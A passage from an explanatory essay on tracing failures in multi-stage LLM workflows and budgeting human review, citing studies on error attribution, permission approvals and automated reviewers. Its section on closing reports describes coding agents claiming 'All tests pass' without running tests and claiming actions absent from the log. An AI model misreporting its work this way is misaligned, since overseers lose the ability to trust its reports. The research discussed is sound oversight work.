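The replacement has to be something the stage could have produced from its own input. Changing the computing stage's output to a 10.0% rise would also have fixed the page, but that stage correctly divided the numbers it received, 418 and 440, so it doesn't need repair.

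This experiment shows which stage failed but not why. The prompt may not mention restatements, or a new layout may have put the five-year summary first. The developer can test each explanation by changing one thing and rerunning the extraction, then try the fix on his other test accounts in case it causes errors there.

Agents are harder to rerun from the middle because the developer has to restore the files and web pages as they were. Wang and colleagues found that errors tend to enter agent runs early. They estimate that even returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

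### When two stages are jointly at fault

The commentary that misses the warehouse sale is harder to diagnose. The extraction stage left out the one-off gain of 8. The computing stage returns only figures and percentages, so it would drop a note about the gain even if it received one. The developer's reruns might look like this:

| What the developer changes | Correct pages in ten reruns |
|---|---|
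| Nothing | 0 |
| Adds the gain to the extraction output | 0 |
| Has the computing stage pass notes along | 0 |
| Both | 9 |

Each repair looks useless on its own, so a developer who undoes every change that fails will never find that the two work together. Keeping the corrected extraction in place when returning to step 2 avoids this problem. In the new trace, the gain appears in the first output but not in the second, which points to the computing stage.

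Sometimes repairing either stage is enough, as when the extraction stage returns a fifth figure and the code in the computing stage uses the wrong one. Putting the extra figure in a separate field during extraction would correct the page, and so would making the code read the labels. The experiment cannot attribute the fault to one stage, because the fault is a mismatch between the format the first stage produces and the format the second expects. The developer can choose the repair that is less likely to break other cases.

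Agent runs can also contain a second fault. In eight of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the second fault was in the software that ran the agents.

### How Ought found and split weak stages

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes an early use of this kind of diagnosis on real tasks. The research organisation Ought had built Elicit, an assistant for finding and reading academic papers. The first stage of its basic workflow picked the paragraph most relevant to a question, and the second answered from that paragraph. Reppert and colleagues ran the workflow on papers for which they had correct answers, read the traces of the failures, and split or otherwise improved the weak stage. Their trace viewer, ICE, displays the prompt, input and output of every call, and can list all calls to a given stage.

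One task was to report how well the participants in each group of a clinical trial had kept to their treatment. The basic workflow got 53% of 135 answers right. About 80% of its errors (51) were false claims that the paper did not mention this information. In all 51 cases, the first stage had picked a paragraph that did not contain the answer.

Reppert and colleagues then applied the replacement described above to a whole test set, giving the second stage the correct passages. Accuracy rose to 77%. It would have risen to about 91% if the choice of paragraph had been the only fault in those 51 cases. So the answering stage must also have failed on many of them, or else given wrong answers to some questions that had been answered correctly before.

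A better way of selecting paragraphs raised accuracy to 61%, and adding examples for the answering stage raised it to 70%. Adding a stage that discarded some of the selected paragraphs lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%.

| Task | Test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Name the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
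| Name the groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Describe how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |

For questions about papers on language processing, they report a rise from 38% to 69%.

For the placebo question, they split the work in two ways. One part identified the groups in the trial and checked whether any had received a placebo, and the other applied the question to each paragraph separately. They found from the traces that almost all the improvement came from the second part. A simple keyword search did nearly as well on this question (94%), but it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

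The reported gains may be somewhat overstated. The numbers of diagnosed failures match the error rates on the test sets, so some of the cases used to diagnose failures may also have been used to measure the improvement. The stages are also dated, since a current model could read a whole paper in one call.

### How well people and models locate errors

Two stages and a known answer make diagnosis fairly easy. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied longer runs in which several agents work together. Their Who&When dataset contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 such systems. For each log, experts named the responsible agent and the *decisive error*. If Z is 1 when a run fails and 0 when it succeeds, step t is a decisive error when

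Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. The definition also allows later steps to change so that they are correct. This makes it easier to identify a single faulty step, but it hides faults that steps cause jointly. In the warehouse example, the error would be attributed only to the extraction stage, assuming that the computing stage would preserve the improvement.

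The three experts spent 84 hours on the logs, or about 27 minutes per log, partly because they had to visit the websites the agents used. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. The table averages the results over both kinds of system in the dataset, with and without the correct answer to the task.

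| How the model read the log | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| By repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first error | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The model was far better at identifying the agent than the step, and even the best method hardly beat guessing at the step. Its answers could still have helped a person decide roughly where to start reading. On the longer logs, which all came from one hand-built system, the model's answer was within five steps of the labelled error 43% of the time when it read the whole log at once. All three methods also identified the agent that most often caused that system's failures.

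These scores come from 2024 and early 2025 models, and newer models would probably do better. The labels are also open to dispute. When Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 88 of the runs without seeing the labels, it placed the start of the failure at the same step as the labels in 40 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. When it chose an earlier step, this was usually because the wrong assumption was already in the plan.

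A text search also showed that a content filter had stopped 26 of the 58 runs by the hand-built system. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The filter had blocked a call by the orchestrator, the agent in charge, but in 21 of the 25 runs the labels attribute the failure to a different agent. A method that correctly attributed those 21 failures to the blocked call would be scored as wrong.

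People who label such runs independently don't always agree either. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a similar benchmark, used three annotators with at least a year's experience of debugging these systems. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement (Krippendorff's alpha).

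*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set models the broader task of finding and classifying every error in a trace. Its 148 traces of web research and software repair contain 841 errors. A person needed 30 to 40 minutes to annotate a trace, and four rounds of verification brought the total to almost two hours. In the traces used to measure agreement, reviewers changed the labels on just over 5% of the recorded operations. This is weaker evidence that the labels are reliable than agreement between independent annotators would be, because a reviewer may let a doubtful label stand.

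Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at publication in May 2025, scored only 11% when both the place and the category had to be right. For place alone, its accuracy was 54.6% on web research and 23.8% on software repair, so it was more useful as a guide to where to look than the 11% suggests. Models did worse on longer traces, and some traces ran to millions of tokens, more than any of the models could process.

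### Naming the kind of failure

A developer with many failed runs may want to know which kinds of failure recur before tracing any of them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) derives a list of 14 kinds, called MAST, from 150 traces and applies it to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. The kinds are grouped into faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in verification. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), these groups correspond to three places to put a check: the instructions to each agent, the handoffs, and the criteria for finished work.

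People applied the MAST labels consistently, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance). *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that a model's labels matched those of experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Recognising a kind of failure therefore seems easier than finding the step where it began, though the studies used different data and measures. Models are less consistent when they have less information. In *MAESTRO* (2026), model judges that received only the final response and the correct answer disagreed about the detailed causes of failures.

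Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied MAST to agents that handle IT incidents, because a success rate alone doesn't show where the runs go wrong. A fairly small sample of failed runs may be enough to identify most types of failure. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), random samples of 50 from 3,211 failed traces covered all the broad categories in a different list of failures and 81% of the 26 specific ones. The rarest categories appeared only in samples of thousands of traces.

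But a label doesn't identify the stage to repair. Wang and colleagues assigned the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16, invented information in 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. In the financial report, the same label would cover both the 440 and the missing warehouse gain, which need different repairs.

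Tracing a few runs that ended well is also worthwhile. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling individual steps, describes a run that reached a correct answer despite eight wasted search cycles and a verification that the agent's own reasoning contradicted.

### Reasons that did not produce the output

Much of the text in a trace is written by a model, and it can lead people to blame the wrong stage. Suppose the extraction stage returns "2024 revenue: 440, taken from the income statement". An analyst who believes the stated source will look for the fault in a later stage. But the model generated that statement along with the figure, and it may not describe how the model arrived at the figure. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites two 2023 studies in which models' written reasoning differed from the process that produced their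 answers.

The developer can test the reason by removing the five-year summary from the accounts and rerunning the extraction several times. If the stage now returns 380, the summary caused the 440, whatever source the model named.

The 2023 paper on question decomposition claims in its title that splitting the work makes written reasoning more trustworthy. In its method, a model answers each subquestion in a separate context. The claim is plausible, because a call that receives only its own subquestion cannot shape its answer to fit a conclusion it has already reached. Splitting the work also makes it easier to trace where information came from. In the plain version of the financial report, for example, the writing stage can only have got the change in revenue from the computing stage.

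The reason stated within a stage can still be false, though. Re-grounding also weakens the guarantee between stages, because a writing stage that has the accounts may take a figure straight from them instead of from the earlier output. Re-grounding therefore recovers lost accuracy but makes a failure harder to trace. The developer can alter the figure in the earlier output and see whether the page changes to find out which source the writing stage used.

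Later evidence shows that dividing the work does not remove the problem. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems that divide tasks among several agents, and found a mismatch between reasoning and action in 43 of them. In the experiments with planted tool errors, models also often wrote down the correct value and then answered with the false one. Neither study compared separate calls with a single call, so separate calls may still reduce the mismatch.

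### Closing reports that do not match the run

An agent usually ends with a message about what it did, and a busy analyst may read nothing else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such messages with what had happened in 5,851 sessions of developers using coding agents. They had the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions, and its closing report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software keeps the log.

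A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. A model that read only the report and tried to list the types of action in the log scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The 9.4% mostly reflects how short the reports are. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence about updating twelve files would count as a reference to one, and four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. Reports were also short in sessions that went well. The share of actions left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher when developers later changed or removed the agent's code.

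False claims about results are a more serious problem. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another said it had created a request to merge its changes, but the log contained no such action. Of 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, a hand check found that 63 had no support in the log. The sample deliberately covered a range of verdicts, so this proportion is not the rate for all claims.

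A model had labelled 66 of the same 99 claims as supported, while the hand check found support for 36. The two agreed on only 56% of the claims (kappa 0.185), and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's count of unsupported claims. A model used to check closing reports may therefore accept too many unsupported claims.

They also conclude that reports drift towards the plan when the agent departs from it. The further the actions were from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation comes from how they built the measures. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. The drift may be real, but the correlation probably overstates it.

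Suppose the financial agent writes "All figures checked against the income statement" in its closing report. The analyst can search the log to see whether the agent opened the income statement. If it opened only the five-year summary, the claim is false and she knows where the 440 came from. If it did open the statement, it may still have misread it, so she has to compare the figure with the accounts herself.

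## Budgeting human review as the number of steps grows

The analyst can check one claim against the accounts in a minute or two, but checking every output of every run can take weeks, and each added stage increases that time. The developer can estimate the review time before the workflow goes into use and decide where to spend it.

### A cost model for human review

Leaving aside the price of the model calls, a year of running a workflow costs about

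D + R × Σ w sᵢ mᵢ + R × Σ fᵢ (1 − sᵢ dᵢ) Lᵢ.

D is the cost of design and upkeep. The middle part is the cost of review, and the last part is the cost of the errors that remain. R is the number of runs, w is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, and Σ means adding up over all the stages. The other letters describe a single stage, i:

- sᵢ is the share of its outputs that a person reviews, and mᵢ is how many minutes each review takes.
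- fᵢ, dᵢ and Lᵢ are the error rate, catch rate and average loss, as in the rule for a single gate, but fᵢ counts only errors that the stage itself makes.

To keep things simple, the model assumes that only a review of the stage that made an error can catch it.

Suppose a workflow has eight stages and runs 500 times a year, and each review takes one minute. Reviewing every stage takes 8 × 500 = 4,000 minutes, or 66.7 hours. Reviewing only two stages takes 16.7 hours. At €60 an hour, that saves €3,000 a year.

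Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the six stages that nobody reads. As with a gate, a review pays for itself when fᵢ × dᵢ × Lᵢ is greater than its cost, w × mᵢ. If an error costs €200 and the reviewer catches half of them, a one-minute review pays for itself when the stage makes an error in more than 1% of runs. A stage that does arithmetic in ordinary code should have an error rate well below that, while one that extracts figures from untidy accounts is probably above it.

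For a workflow that runs rarely, design and upkeep matter more than review. If design and upkeep take 60 hours a year, they add 7.2 minutes to each run when there are 500 runs a year and 72 minutes when there are 50.

A reviewer may also have to read the same output more than once. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who work with coding agents. Some felt they had to review all of an agent's code again after it fixed one problem, because it might have changed something elsewhere. If a quarter of the outputs in the eight-stage workflow need one new version, and the reviewer reads each new version in full, total review time rises from 66.7 hours to 83.3.

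### Why connections can grow faster than stages

In a workflow where each stage passes its output only to the next, n stages have n − 1 interfaces. If every stage can feed every later one, the first stage has n − 1 interfaces with later stages, the second has n − 2, and so on down to one, for a total of n(n − 1)/2.

| Stages | Interfaces in a line | Interfaces if every stage feeds every later one |
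|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 28 |
| 16 | 15 | 120 |

A reviewer must read n outputs per run, whether the n stages are in a line or all connected. The extra work comes from checking whether each stage used the earlier outputs correctly. At one minute per interface and 500 runs, these checks take 58 hours for eight stages in a line and 233 hours if they are all connected. With 16 stages, they take 125 and 1,000 hours.

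The larger numbers are upper limits, and most fixed workflows are much closer to a line. An agent can come closer to these limits because its earlier results usually stay in its context, where any later step may use them.

These growth rates come from arithmetic, and no published experiment seems to have measured them. An experiment could give reviewers workflows of four, eight and 16 stages with similar planted errors, then record how long they took and which errors they missed. The time per stage might rise in longer workflows, because later outputs depend on more earlier ones. It might also fall if reviewers start to skim, but they would then miss more errors.

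### How long agents run before a person steps in

One way to limit human review is to keep runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems that were in use or on trial. Among the 60 systems with data on run length, 68% took no more than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for longer.

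Builders interviewed for the study said they limited steps for several reasons, including the difficulty of the problem, unpredictable planning and slow responses, so saving reviewers' time was only part of the explanation. The limits may have risen since the survey closed in October 2025, because agents can now work for much longer.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 also kept tasks small. They oversaw the agent in four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning the task with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it run, partly because small tasks finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing the result, and many took shortcuts there. Some checked the plan and assumed the agent had followed it, and others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

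Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and nobody timed them. The interviews therefore show the kinds of work oversight involves, but we can't use them to set values in the cost model.

### What happens after fifty approval requests

The cost model treats the catch rate dᵢ as fixed, but it may fall as people review more. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it submits. The 97% alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably safe.

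The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

In the example above, where the reviewer caught half of the errors, a one-minute review was worthwhile if the stage made an error in more than 1% of runs. That threshold rises to about 3% if the reviewer catches 17% of errors, and to 10% if the reviewer catches 5%. Adding reviews therefore makes each one less worthwhile if it lowers the catch rate.

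Far fewer reviews may even catch as many errors. Suppose 100 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who sees all of them late in long sessions refuses about five. If she saw a random 30% of all requests and stayed as alert as people are early in a session, she would see about 30 of the dangerous ones and also refuse about five.

That calculation assumes the number of requests caused the decline. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. They were also working in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. And Anthropic was using the study to justify a product in which software approves most actions.

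Experience may change how people divide their attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have replaced routine approvals with occasional intervention, but the data do not show whether they stopped more errors.

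### Review in a company of 802 developers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest record of what happens when output grows faster than review. It covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it is merged.

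The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The percentages show only part of the change because the total number of pull requests was growing. The table converts the paper's rounded figures into pull request counts, starting from 100.

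| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median size of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

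The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A manager planning for more output might conclude that people can carefully review only a fairly fixed amount of work and will quickly approve the rest.

Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. note that these measures miss many defects, service failures and later maintenance problems. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, so results may differ elsewhere.

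The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI research and development projects, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those written with AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI were closed without an explicit review.

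### Reviewing a sample

In the cost model, the cost and benefit of review are both proportional to the share of outputs reviewed, so by that calculation the analyst should review all of a stage's outputs or none. But the model doesn't account for her not knowing the error rates in advance. Sampling makes sense because it lets her estimate them.

If she reads all eight outputs in a random sample of 50 of the 500 runs, the review takes 6.7 hours instead of 66.7. If she finds no errors, some of the runs she didn't read may still be faulty. Even with 27 faulty runs among the 500, the sample would contain none of them about 5% of the time. If she notices only half of the errors she reads, there could be about 55 faulty runs and she would still have about a 5% chance of finding none.

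Sampling works best for faults that recur. If the extraction stage takes last year's revenue from the five-year summary whenever a company has sold a division, finding one case lets the developer correct the prompt for every later run. Sampling would most likely miss a rare but serious error, such as sending a client's figures to the wrong bank. The developer should review every run that could lead to such an error and sample the rest.

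The sample also needs to be random. If the analyst picks the runs that look interesting, she may find more errors, but she can't use that count to estimate how many errors remain in the runs she didn't check. She could review both a random sample and the interesting runs, and keep the two counts separate.

### Sending selected decisions to people

Teams can also use software to select what people read, as some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did. A model judge scored its confidence in each response, experts reviewed the low-scoring responses, and the team sampled some of the others at random. The random sample matters because a model can be confident in a wrong answer, just as several extractions can all return the same wrong value, 440.

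A confidence score gives little information about why a decision matters. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models that read a coding agent's work and pick out the decisions its user should verify. For instance, an agent might change a scoring rule to accept answers with a similar meaning instead of only exact matches. All the existing tests could still pass, but the scores would measure something different.

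One of their tests used 100 real coding sessions. The researchers cut off each record just before the user gave feedback, then asked eight models to name the decision that needed checking and find the evidence for it. No model scored above 0.61 on any of the three measures.

The researchers also built a method that groups the evidence by what the agent was doing and links related activities, without extra training. For Claude Sonnet 5, it raised the three scores from 0.38–0.48 to 0.48–0.60. The gains were smaller for some models, and two of one model's scores fell slightly.

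The answers in this test came from what users said later, so the test can't include harmful decisions that users never noticed, where a monitor would be most useful. Two other tests partly make up for this omission by including gaps and changes that the researchers introduced themselves.

When a monitor routes only some of an agent's decisions to an analyst, she can catch only the errors among them. If an agent makes 40 decisions, four of them wrong, and the monitor sends her eight, including two of the wrong ones, she reads a fifth as much but can catch at most half of the errors. If she catches half of those she sees, she catches one of the four. Reading all 40 would catch more errors only if she could still find more than one of the four while reading five times as much.

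### Using a model as the reviewer

A model can also make the decision itself. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check in Claude Code blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had caught.

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated check for every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is six more than the automated check alone. For this kind of decision, a second layer of routine human approval seems to add very little.

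Those figures don't include how often the check blocks safe commands, which also takes time. The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious. In a harder test with synthetic attacks, some of which Anthropic used to improve the check, it still missed 7% of them. The product returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

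Recognising a command that deletes files is very different from recognising that 440 is the wrong revenue figure. The analyst would have to write and maintain the model reviewer's criteria, as with any automatic gate. The hours spent on this belong in D, so they matter less as the number of runs grows.

### Voting on very small steps

For some tasks, repeated model calls can entirely replace human review of individual steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A person who spent a minute checking each move would need about 17,500 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work.

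Their system decided each move separately, asking the model repeatedly until one answer had k more votes than any other. It also discarded responses with warning signs such as bad formatting, because these often indicated faulty reasoning. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the correct move wins with probability

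pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The chance of a flawless run of s steps is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power s. If a single model answer is right with probability 0.99 and there is no voting, a million-step run has practically no chance of success. Requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by three votes raises that chance to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%.

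The cost follows from a standard result about random walks, known as the gambler's ruin problem. When the correct answer almost always wins, the average number of calls is about

s × k / (2p − 1).

With a lead of four, this comes to about 4.1 calls per step, or 4.3 million in total, and the cost is that total times the price of a call. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. For ten disks and 1,023 moves, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of success, so a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one vote larger.

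Several features of the puzzle made this possible. Meyerson and colleagues defined a step in advance, so nobody had to work out how to split the task during the run. Each call needed only the information for its own move. Software could compare two proposed moves exactly, and the model was more likely to propose the correct move than any particular wrong one.

The extraction stage in the financial report may fail this last condition. Suppose the layout of the accounts leads the model to return 380 only 40% of the time and 440 the rest. Requiring a lead of four votes would lower the chance of getting 380 to about 16%, because voting favors the more common answer. Voting is hard to apply to the writing stage for a different reason. Two good paragraphs rarely match word for word, so someone would have to decide when they count as the same answer.

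For the million-step run, people still had to define the steps, write the prompts and decide which responses to discard. They did not have to repeat this work for each move, so the method suits long, uniform tasks much better than a report with four very different stages.

### Paying people to label steps once

People can also judge steps during a model's training, so that users don't have to judge every step later. Two projects from OpenAI show how much work this takes.

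In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, repeating the process until one summary covered the whole book. A 100,000-word novel takes almost seven hours to read at 250 words a minute, but the people training the model could judge a summary of one section, or of several earlier summaries, without reading the rest of the book.

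That made each judgement much less work, but it could not show whether the final summary represented the book well. To judge that, the researchers needed people who had read the whole book. Those readers gave about 5% of the model's summaries six out of seven, roughly the average score for summaries written by people. Many of the others read like lists of events. Someone reviewing sections separately could easily miss this fault, because each part may be accurate even if the full summary doesn't connect them.

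*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used human labels to train a second model to score each step of a solution, so that it could choose the best of many attempts. Its dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 of these labels on steps in solutions to mathematics problems. At an assumed ten seconds per label, the labelling would take more than 2,200 hours.

When choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, this model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on whether final answers were correct. The two models had different training data, so step labels may not explain the whole gap.

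The researchers saved human time in two ways. People stopped labelling a solution at its first wrong step, and software gave them mainly solutions that looked convincing but had wrong answers. In a smaller experiment, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful for training. The selection is a form of routing, and it worked because software could compare each final answer with a known one.

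Later work tried to replace the human labels with extra model calls. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), a model finishes a solution several times from each intermediate step. A step gets a better label if more of those attempts reach the known answer. The label can be wrong, since the model may recover from a bad step or fail after a good one. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that step checkers trained on these labels performed worse than those trained on labels from people or from a model judge.

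In the cost model, all of this training belongs in D. The developer of a financial workflow might benefit from a step checker that somebody else paid to train, but that checker would have been trained on mathematics problems. Nobody has labelled hundreds of thousands of accounting decisions for his workflow, and automatic labels would still require an answer key, which only someone like the analyst can supply.

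### Whether review work disappears or moves

Several writers argue that automation shifts review elsewhere but doesn't eliminate it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that when people stop watching each step, checking moves into permissions, logs, tests and procedures for undoing mistakes. Someone has to design these and act on what they reveal.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents to see how many of these arrangements were described clearly. Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37, but only six made clear where someone could intervene before an action took effect, and only two explained how to recover afterwards. They chose the documents for their detail, and companies may have controls they don't describe in public. Still, a log gives users more to read but little control if they can't undo an action.

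Review can move from code to tests. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that when a model writes both the code and its tests, people also have to check that the tests match what they wanted. They call this "a lateral shift, not reduction, in cognitive load", but add that a carefully written test can save repeated work. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggested that people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the test cases.

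Whether moving the work saves time depends on how often people reuse the workflow. Suppose the analyst spends 25 hours a year building and retesting a model reviewer for the eight-stage workflow. The reviewer flags 10% of the outputs, and she spends two minutes on each. She also reads a random 5% of the others, spending one minute on each.

| Runs per year | Reviewing every output | Using the model reviewer |
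|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.3 hours | 28.3 hours |
| 250 | 33.3 hours | 33.2 hours |
| 500 | 66.7 hours | 41.3 hours |
| 2,000 | 266.7 hours | 90.3 hours |

Below about 250 runs, the model reviewer makes more work for her than it saves. Above that, it saves her a growing share of the work, although the comparison covers only her time and not how many errors each method misses.

So "moved, not removed" is too strong as a general rule, though the figures from He and colleagues support a narrower version. The company's human reviewers were busier, but they did not have to review every additional change, because software took on part of the work and some of the scrutiny disappeared. The study did not count the hours people spent setting up and maintaining the automated reviewers, so it does not show how much human work the company saved overall.

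Moving review also changes which skills people practise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on decades of research into automation and early studies of people using language models to argue that long use of automation weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires. If they are right, an experienced analyst's catch rate would fall over the years even if her workload stayed the same, though how quickly is uncertain. Reviewing a random sample of complete runs would give her regular practice at comparing figures with the accounts. The developer could also add a few known errors to the sample, as in the earlier test of her catch rate, to see whether it is falling.
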